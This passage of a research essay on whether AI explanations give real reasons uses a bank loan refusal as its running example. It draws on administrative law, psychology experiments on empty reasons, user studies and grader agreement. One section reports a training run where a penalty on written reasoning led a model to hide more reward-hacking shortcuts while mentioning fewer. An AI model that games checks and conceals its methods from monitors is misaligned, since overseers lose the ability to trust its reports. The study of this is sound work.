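One published example shows that an expert label of "unfaithful" can be only loosely connected to faithfulness. A model had to say what the word "coma" originally stood for. It chose the correct option, that the word never stood for any phrase, and explained that the word comes from Greek. The experts labelled this reasoning unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier steps without explanation, but it is hard to see which step it overturned.

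Shen and colleagues then tested 11 automatic methods against these labels. They scored each method from 0 to 100 using F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful reasoning and raises few false alarms. An AI judge that read the whole text usually did best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, it scored 77.7, compared with 47.9 for a method that inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

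Shen and colleagues conclude that AI judges are the better detectors, but their comparison favours the judge. The experts made their labels by reading the text, and the judge did the same with much the same definitions. The other method tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, so its low score may partly mean that the labels don't capture what it detects. Shen and colleagues leave to future work whether the visible signs match the models' actual decision processes.

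The judge also did worse on explanations from a stronger model. Its score on the logic questions fell to 54.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, possibly because that model's false explanations looked better.

### Changing the case

A more direct test is to change the question and observe how the model responds. Tests of counterfactual simulatability, such as the one used to calculate Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain, check whether an explanation helps predict that response.

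The alterations must be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a predictor has to guess the weight the model would assign to the bill, which the explanation doesn't give. To avoid this problem, the researchers mostly used real records, such as those of heart patients, that differed from the original in at most two features.

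Their most interesting result is that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, not just reasons anyone might offer for the answer.

They also found that explanations of income predictions were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the person's education had been changed in the record as when it had not. Changes to sex, race and age made almost no difference. The misleading explanations seem to have come more from the models' trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts than from concealing a bias.

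This study used AI models as predictors, but people read refusal letters. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) designed a test in which human participants and AI judges predict a model's follow-up answers with and without its explanation.

*Would this change your answer?* looks for the causes of odd model behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it. A full investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars.

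A bank could do the same with a disputed loan refusal by running the application again with only the postcode changed. If the model then approves the loan, the postcode affected the decision and the refusal letter left it out.

The same researchers tried to predict the results of such experiments without running them, using three tools that read a model's internal activity. None improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. At least for now, repeating the case with a change is more informative than looking inside the model.

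### A penalty on written reasoning

Training a model to score well on a rubric is risky if the rubric can only judge text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google found evidence of this risk by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that earns a good grade without properly doing the task, such as a program written only to pass the tests.

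*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

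If the 26 percent rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would rise from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would fall from 89 to about 80. Someone who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

This was one small run, not part of any released model, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the mechanism is general, because a model can improve its score on a text-based rubric by changing either how it decides or how it writes, and the rubric rewards both equally. If the bank penalised letters that mention postcodes, its model might learn to leave postcodes out of its letters and still refuse the same people.

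The legal categories could make this worse, because contradictions and gaps sometimes reveal that an explanation is false, and a model trained to avoid those defects would remove the clues. The rubric is safer as a check on explanations that the developers have not trained the model to optimise. According to Dragan and Popa, Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A bank could still reward a model for clear letters without rewarding or penalising its reasoning, although nobody has shown that this keeps the reasoning honest.

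Experimental results make a better training target. *Would this change your answer?* trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The researchers had already made each edit and recorded the result, so a well-written but wrong answer received no credit. The improvement carried over to other sources of prompts and to planted hints. But training the models to write full explanations, which an applicant needs, had mixed results.

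### Pretext in American law

The lists of defective reasons have no category for a reason that an authority argues well but that is not its real one. American administrative law deals with such reasons under separate rules.

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) summarises the rule from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) as allowing courts to uphold an agency's action only on grounds the agency relied on at the time. In that case, the managers of a utility holding company had bought shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let those shares take part on equal terms. The SEC relied on court precedents about the duties of trustees, but the Supreme Court found that they did not support the refusal. The SEC then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the decision, but the Court would not consider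 a ground the SEC had not used when it made the decision. The SEC later reached the same result on the new ground, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

The *Chenery* rule holds an agency to its stated reason but does not establish whether that reason was genuine. The Supreme Court faced that question in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support his decision but held, five to four, that his stated reason was "contrived", and the matter went back to his department.

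The evidence of pretext came from outside his written decision:

- Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, months before the Justice Department asked for it.
- His staff had looked for another agency to make the request. They first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.
- Commerce officials had contributed to the Justice Department's letter of request.
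- The Justice Department had declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Courts don't usually look for such evidence. They review the record the agency has compiled, and they inquire into officials' motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. In this case the record grew by more than 12,000 pages, and the trial judge also ordered that the challengers be allowed to question officials. The Supreme Court considered the order premature but justified by what the larger record showed. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of the agency's otherwise adequate reason.

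The Court also made clear that an agency may have unstated motives as well as its stated one. American credit law is stricter, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. If debt and postcode were both principal reasons for the refusal, a letter that mentioned only the debt would give a genuine reason but still violate Regulation B.

Courts are reluctant to question officials because doing so intrudes on the work of government. Rerunning a loan application through software hardly raises that concern, so an auditor of an AI model should need much less suspicion before looking beyond the text of its explanation. The Chubut tribunal's view that deliberation is secret is also no reason to protect a model from such tests.

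### Can an explanation give the actual reasons?

Babic and Cohen argue that the leading methods for explaining AI cannot reveal why a model made a decision. They mainly mean separate algorithms, such as LIME, that produce an explanation afterwards, which they call "insincere-by-design". They object that these explanations are not unique, not sincere and available only after the event. People therefore cannot use them to plan what to do next, to learn the real reasons or to decide whether anyone deserves blame.

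Their alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points. If the bank scored applications this way, the factors that lowered the applicant's score would be the actual reasons for the refusal. Babic and Cohen accept that a simple model is sometimes less accurate, but they think it is better to choose openly between accuracy and simplicity than to rely on explanations that may be false.

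The objection about uniqueness is the strongest. If two methods give different reasons for the same refusal, the applicant cannot know which to challenge. Timing alone matters less. An official who writes down her true reasons the next morning has not invented them, and *Chenery* excludes new grounds but does not exclude a late record of the original ones.

The objection is harder to apply to a language model's explanations of its own answers. Mayne and colleagues found that these are more useful than other models' explanations, which is good evidence that they are not just plausible stories. But the explanations raised predictors' accuracy by only 4 to 11 percentage points, and those of well-known commercial models misled all five predictors about 6 to 9 percent of the time. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations by two Qwen models did not help predictors. The results may differ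 because Mayne and colleagues mostly used records with a few listed features, which are easier to name in an explanation than whatever influences an open-ended conversation.

Babic and Cohen's argument is therefore too strong if it covers every explanation a model writes, but it is right about the individual case. An auditor with thousands of explanations can learn something about how a model decides, even if one in fifteen is badly misleading. The applicant has only one letter and can't tell whether it is misleading. If the bank won't use a simpler model, it should at least rerun her application with a different postcode before it signs the letter.

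## How readers respond to empty explanations

The loan applicant cannot tell from the bank's letter whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but she can see whether the letter gives any. In the 1970s, psychologists began testing whether people notice when a reason is empty. Their results matter for a rubric because the easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask readers whether it satisfied them, which works only if empty explanations leave them dissatisfied.

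### The photocopier experiment

The best-known test took place beside a photocopier at the City University of New York. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people just before they started copying and ask to use the machine first. The experimenter mentioned having 5 or 20 pages and then made one of three requests:

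- a bare request, "May I use the xerox machine?";
- the same request with an empty reason, "because I have to make copies"; or
- the same request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush".

Saying "I have to make copies" adds nothing to a request to use a photocopier, because everyone who uses one has to make copies. Such empty reasons, which researchers call "placebic" after the placebo, closely resemble merely apparent reasons.

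The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit, as long as the request comes with something that sounds like a reason. When the favour is larger, they pay attention to the reason itself.

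Popular accounts often leave out the big favours and report that any "because" works. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) criticises these accounts and recalculates the results. Each group had only 15 to 25 people. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, which is just statistically significant. The evidence that it works better for small favours than for big ones is weaker, because that difference is also 33 points but has a standard error of 19. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5 percent agreed without a reason, 50 percent with the empty one and 62.5 percent with the real one.

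In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Valerie Folkes partly repeated the experiment, and two of her studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the result. She also found that people were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they listened to the reason even when the request was ordinary. But not wanting to wait is a poor reason rather than an empty one, so her studies did not exactly test the original claim. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular version.

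### Empty explanations in an app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. For example, the empty explanation for requesting personal details was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version added that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs.

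On a five-point scale, the median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other questions, the median response was the same for empty and real explanations. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that the scope and content were "just right", as did eight of the ten who saw real ones.

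The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Even if explanations made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 to 4 about 9 percent of the time. The text about lunch also had some content, because it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. People who chose the salad after reading the text said they wanted the best result for their mother.

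Eiband and colleagues therefore did not test their results for significance. All their participants had a background in IT, and choosing a lunch carries little risk, so the study cannot show how people would react to an empty explanation of a medical or financial decision. Its most useful proposal is that researchers, who usually compare an explanation with no explanation, should also compare it with an empty one. Without the group that saw empty text, Eiband and colleagues would have attributed the whole rise in trust, from 3 to 5, to the content of the real explanations.

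Empty or poor explanations do not always increase trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed an AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none.

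### Satisfied readers who learned nothing

A larger study compared what people thought of explanations with what they learned from them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) divided 189 Americans into three equal groups and asked them to choose the best age for various people to start claiming Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the correct answer. One group also read an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another read an empty one, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and the third read none. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without help.

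In the test, people who read informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who read empty ones (p = 0.0025). Those who read no explanation were wrong by 2.87 years, so empty explanations were no better than none. Yet the two groups that read explanations differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the AI agent.

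This is good evidence against using satisfaction to grade explanations, but the wording of the questions matters. Two of the three statements in the satisfaction score were about enjoying the agent or working with it, which even a perfect explanation might not affect. People also rated statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases. Those ratings were slightly higher for the informative explanations, but the study was too small to show whether the two kinds of explanation differed. The ratings also correlated moderately with test performance, while satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with it. Asking readers whether an explanation helped them understand therefore seems better than asking whether they were pleased, but it doesn't replace testing them.

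The researchers wrote these explanations themselves. An AI model's empty explanation might be longer and more fluent, and perhaps harder to recognise.

### Explanations and wrong answers

Experiments with explanations by language models have mostly tested whether they make people accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last column shows how well people thought each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

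| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Justification, right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. People's ratings of justification show that they noticed when an explanation was missing, but they rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically, even though three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

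A second experiment found a smaller effect on a different task. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict students' exam results or adults' incomes with the help of GPT-4o. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03) and did not significantly change their accuracy. Neutral explanations increased reliance more than extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggeration. An unplanned analysis suggests that much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

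Other experiments found that explanations help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. A language model's explanations increased agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5 to 89.2 percent and recovery from wrong ones from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people judged the more reliable of two AI responses more trustworthy in 165 of 300 cases with explanations and 84 of 300 without.

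These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT logic question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, whereas someone who doesn't know the population of Brazil can't tell whether the figure in an explanation is correct.

None of these four experiments compared informative explanations with empty ones. They show that a fluent explanation can make people too trusting, but not how much of that trust depends on the explanation's content.

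### Sources, counterarguments and warnings

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and slightly increased agreement with right ones. This happened even though people opened a source in only about 28 percent of those cases.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained naturally occurring contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

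Another approach is to present both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. They divided participants into five groups of 25, four of which appear in the table. The last column shows how often people said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

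| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but they most often called the one-sided explanation helpful. A developer who chose the format with the best ratings would have chosen the one that led people to accept wrong answers most often.

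The differences between groups are less certain than they look because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The standard error of a difference between two groups is therefore about 7 percentage points, roughly the size of the improvement from showing both sides. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points and of right answers by 14. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues warn that full reasoning can hide errors.

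The counterarguments can also be empty. In the published example, the AI's answer is correct, and the counterargument mostly lists mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two. Such general doubts could make readers more cautious without showing them where to check for errors.

The evidence on warnings is less clear, and even a successful warning would not supply the reasons missing from an empty letter. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduces overreliance, but often takes people more time. Two other papers summarise a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson differently. Marusich and colleagues report that persistent disclaimers tended to improve people's judgement of when to rely on the AI, but Palod and colleagues report that the interventions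 reduced overreliance without improving that judgement.

### What to ask a grader

Ratings of satisfaction or trust cannot reliably detect merely apparent reasons, because readers can be equally satisfied with a text that teaches them something and one that doesn't. A rubric should instead have graders check what the text adds to the decision. For example, a grader could try to write down one ground for the refusal that she learned from the bank's letter. She could do this with the detailed letter but not with the bare refusal, even if she found the bare refusal polite.

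AI graders may need the same instruction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the accuracy of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Some forecasts came with an explanation written for a different week, which a court would probably call irrelevant reasons. The models' average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Neither explanation significantly improved their accuracy. The increase in confidence with the wrong explanation was small and just missed statistical significance, and the researchers did not ask the models to assess the explanations.

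In another test, the researchers fed the forecasting model implausible figures. The AI judges recognised 30 percent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15 percent when they saw one.

The photocopier experiment offers some counter-evidence, because the empty reason did not make people more likely to agree to a big favour. Someone who has just been refused a mortgage may read the bank's letter much more carefully than people read explanations of a lunch menu. The evidence for this is thin, though. For big favours, the real reason's advantage over the other two requests was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Eiband and colleagues left high-risk decisions for future work.

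Even if the applicant reads more carefully, the people who evaluate explanations usually have less at stake than the applicant. A grader with two hundred refusal letters to read loses nothing by passing an empty one, so her position is closer to that of the person granting a small favour. Making her write down each letter's ground for refusal forces her to look for it.

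## Whether graders can identify the defects

A grader who writes down each letter's ground for refusal still has to decide whether the letter is defective and which label fits, and a second grader may decide differently. Researchers usually measure the agreement between two graders, corrected for chance, with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

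A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more often than chance would produce.

### The same agreement, two different kappas

Suppose two graders, A and B, label 100 letters from each of two banks as "merely apparent" or "sufficient". The table uses invented numbers.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Both say apparent | 20 | 1 |
| Only A says apparent | 10 | 9 |
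| Only B says apparent | 5 | 6 |
| Both say sufficient | 65 | 84 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 60% | 84.4% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.04 |

For the first bank, A labels 30 letters "apparent" and B labels 25. If they assigned labels at random at the same rates, both would choose "apparent" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5 percent of the time and "sufficient" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 60 percent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. The graders agree just as often about the second bank, but they label so few of its letters "apparent" that they would agree nearly as often by chance.

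Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when graders almost always agree. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students then checked whether each analysis contained four required steps, such as asking whether the state's interference was lawful. The students agreed 97 percent of the time, but a version of kappa for several graders was only 0.14. The researchers call this a known artefact, because nearly every step was present and chance agreement was therefore very high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators rated an AI model's written output about court judgments, likewise calls kappa unstable when most items get the same rating. It also reports Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure,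 which never fell below 0.93.

They are right about the arithmetic, but a low kappa is still a reason for caution. The averages that Raina and colleagues published imply that the students marked a step as missing in only 13 of 720 judgements, and that all three never marked the same step as missing. The students agreed about steps that were present, but it is less clear whether they could agree about missing steps, which are what a grader of reasons is looking for. A simple version of Gwet's measure gives 0.82 for the second bank's letters, although the graders agreed on only one of the 16 letters that either of them had flagged. A fair test of a rubric needs many defective explanations and should report agreement on them separately.

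### Lawyers labelling court reasons

No known study measures how consistently lawyers, judges or AI models apply the courts' labels for defective reasons. The labels' reliability is therefore an open question even for court judgments, where they began.

The closest evidence comes from *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, in which Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) trained law students to label 272 decisions of the Czech Republic's two supreme courts as formalistic or not. One of the five criteria was scarce reasoning, which is close to insufficient reasons. Agreement on the overall label was respectable for such a broad judgement (kappa = 0.65), but the researchers did not measure agreement on scarce reasoning alone.

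The students also labelled the types of argument in each paragraph. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was about 0.95 for arguments from earlier cases but only about 0.2 for arguments from practical consequences. A reader can recognise a citation by its form, but has to interpret the text to decide whether a court is arguing from consequences. Graders may likewise agree more on whether reasons are wholly absent than on whether they are insufficient.

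Better instructions may not close that gap. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four American law students agreed more often once they had a chart that broke each choice into guided questions. But the Czech team tried flowcharts, new definitions and more examples, and got only modest improvements on the three weakest categories. Most of the remaining disagreements were reasonable, and Koref and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in the legal concepts rather than the guidelines. Peru's headings overlap so much that graders may have the same problem with them.

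### A codebook for reasoning failures

Computer scientists have written more detailed instructions for a different task. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that diagnose faults in cloud software. A model receives alerts, such as unusual memory use, and information about how the parts of the system are connected. It must propose three possible causes and justify each one.

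The researchers' codebook covers 16 failures. Each has a definition, signals to look for, a rule for applying the label and a severity scale that goes up to 5. Five of them show how it works:

| Failure | Definition | What the grader must do | Nearest legal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | The model cites an alert that is not in the data | Search up to three times, then quote the claim and write "no match found" | Unjustified premises (Peru) |
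| Evidential insufficiency | The evidence is real but too weak or general for the claim | Go through six points, such as timing and mechanism, and list those that fail | Insufficient reasons |
| Invalid inference | The model commits a logical fallacy | Name the fallacy and quote the premises and the conclusion | Faulty internal reasoning (Peru) |
| Internal contradiction | Two statements cannot both be true | Quote the contradictory statements | Contradictory reasons |
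| Failure to update belief | The model keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | Quote the claim and the evidence | None |

The codebook separates contradictions from invalid inferences, while Peru puts both under one heading. A model contradicts itself if it reports no server errors and then reports several. If it sees one error on one copy of a service and concludes that the whole service is down, it has made an invalid inference without contradicting itself.

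The severity scales are less consistent. A contradiction scores 1 or 2 if its impact is negligible and more if it affects the model's hypotheses, which is similar to Ecuador's severing test. For insufficient evidence, the score depends only on where the fault occurs, so a small gap in all three hypotheses scores higher than a fatal gap in one.

The researchers drafted the codebook from 30 outputs and revised it over seven rounds. In each round, a person and an AI judge labelled 20 new outputs in parallel. GPT-5 then used the final version to label 3,073 records of reasoning by six open-weight models, and two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 of these records. They report an excellent kappa of 0.92, but the reviewers already knew the codebook well. A sample of 30 also contains few examples of the rarer failures, so the overall kappa cannot show that each label is reliable.

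Each record contained about five failures on average. *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the University of Waterloo's web page for the project, lists fabricated evidence and evidential insufficiency as the most common. Arithmetic mistakes were rare. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ produced contradictions and invalid inferences more often than the Qwen models did.

Some failures were strong signs of a wrong diagnosis. When a model fixed on one hypothesis too early, for example, it was at least 45 percent less likely to be right. Records with insufficient evidence, however, were more likely than others to contain the right answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their counting method. A record counted as insufficient if any of its three hypotheses was weak, and as correct if any of them was right, so a record with a correct, well-supported first hypothesis could still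 count as insufficient because its third was weak. Ecuador's court avoids this problem by judging each argument separately.

### Flawed fact-checks

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models check Chinese news claims, provides a larger set of human labels. Eleven models explained their verdicts on 2,000 claims each. Annotators compared these explanations with evidence from fact-checking websites and found 4,891 flawed. Two annotators labelled each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and kappa was 0.76.

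| Category | Flawed explanations | Nearest legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 1,703 | Unjustified premises (Peru) |
| Factual inconsistency (contradicts known facts) | 1,340 | None |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | 716 | Insufficient reasons |
| Under-informativeness | 451 | Insufficient or merely apparent reasons |
| Context inconsistency (misreads the claim) | 362 | Incongruent reasons |
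| Logical inconsistency | 314 | Contradictory reasons |
| Instruction inconsistency (departs from the task) | 5 | Irrelevant reasons |

Most of the legal categories have a counterpart here. But the first two rows, which both concern false statements about the world, make up 62 percent of the flaws. In one case, a model cited a police report to confirm that a butcher in Jilin had killed 12 people, when the police had found that no such crime took place. The annotators could catch the invented report because they had the evidence, which may also help explain why they agreed well with each other.

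Other categories match less closely. *CANDY* has no separate category for an explanation that only restates the verdict. Its example of under-informativeness, that no conclusive evidence shows an apple a day to be good for health, gives little reason but does more than restate the verdict. Its context inconsistency category covers incongruence by distortion but not by omission.

About 91 percent of the flawed explanations accompanied a wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts probably have worse explanations, but the annotators also knew the right answer and may have looked harder for faults when the model got it wrong. That would again mix correctness with sufficiency. Graders could avoid this by judging sufficiency before they see the correct answer.

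### Models as graders

Few organisations can pay people to read thousands of explanations, so AI models will probably do much of the grading. Raina and colleagues compared three AI judges' ratings of how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had carried out each step with their law students' ratings. The judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

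The researchers conclude that the AI judges are consistent but do not measure what people measure. The claim about consistency is fair, but the other is harder to establish because the students barely agreed with one another beyond chance. By a standard formula for averaging several graders, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with scores that noisy. The study is a good reason not to take agreement between AI judges as proof of accuracy, but it can't show whether the judges or the students were more accurate.

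An AI judge might also be persuaded by a bad argument. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested this indirectly with a benchmark called LoFa. A model first had to answer a factual question correctly and resist a false claim stated without argument. It then read as many as three arguments for the false claim, all using the same fallacy. The table shows how often, in percent, three models avoided switching to the wrong answer.

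| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 77 | 93 | 93 |
| Appeal to authority | 59 | 80 | 80 |
| Straw man | 44 | 57 | 85 |
| Equivocation (using a word in two senses) | 26 | 29 | 87 |

The models resisted circular reasoning fairly well, which is encouraging because a circular argument is close to merely apparent reasons. The straw man, which distorts an opponent's argument and answers the distorted version, is close to incongruent reasons and misled both Llama models much more often. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test was easier than grading in one respect, because the models already had the right answer. Even so, circular arguments changed the largest Llama model's answer in 7 percent of cases, although it had just rejected the same claim when no argument was given for it. Some of these changes may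 have occurred because the model was challenged three times.

### Gaps that a model fills in

Insufficient reasons may be harder for a model to notice, because nothing in the text is wrong. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, removing a phrase from 2,678 and replacing words with similar but incorrect ones in the other 1,940. They asked models whether each definition was correct, using both the original and false versions.

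The table shows the percentage of each kind that the models rejected. The last column gives each model's kappa with the answer key, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Phrase removed | Words swapped | Correct definition | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 98.3 | 62.2 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 93.9 | 99.0 | 66.8 | 0.29 |
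| GPT-5 Nano | 87.2 | 96.0 | 67.1 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 77.8 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 94.4 | 98.7 | 83.7 | 0.13 |

Most of the models caught nearly all the false definitions, but the fourth column shows that they rejected nearly all the true ones too. They often did so by claiming that the definition lacked a qualification they had invented. Opus 4.6 caught the fewest false definitions but was the best at telling true from false.

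Every model was worse at detecting removed phrases than swapped words. All the models missed the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which had a phrase removed. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that the missing words were sometimes peripheral or the remaining text too plausible, and they accept that people would also struggle with such cases.

They found a more specific cause in a separate group of 78 false definitions, which both reasoning models accepted and at least one other model rejected. One defined standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative "until a failure occurs", omitting the original words "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 accepted it, but in its explanation it referred to a failure of the primary element. The model had filled in the missing words from its own knowledge and judged the definition as if they were there.

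A grader that fills in missing parts of a reason from its own knowledge would pass explanations that are inadequate for the person who receives them. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her debt payments are 52 percent of her income, but leaves out its limit of 40 percent. A model that knows how banks lend can easily supply a limit and judge the letter sufficient. The applicant may not know that there is a limit, let alone what it is. The opposite error would also be harmful, because a model that invents requirements would mark down letters that tell her everything she needs.

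The root-cause codebook's rule for fabricated evidence suggests a remedy. The rubric could make graders quote the words in the letter that state each required element, such as the applicant's figure and the bank's limit, or write that there are none. If an AI grader made up a quotation, a text search of the letter would reveal it.

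## A scoring rubric built from the legal categories

One rule in a rubric would require graders to quote the words they rely on. Earlier attempts to connect the law with the quality of AI explanations suggest other rules, although most of these attempts start from the law's aims for explanations rather than the defects courts find in reasons.

### From legal duties to properties of explanations

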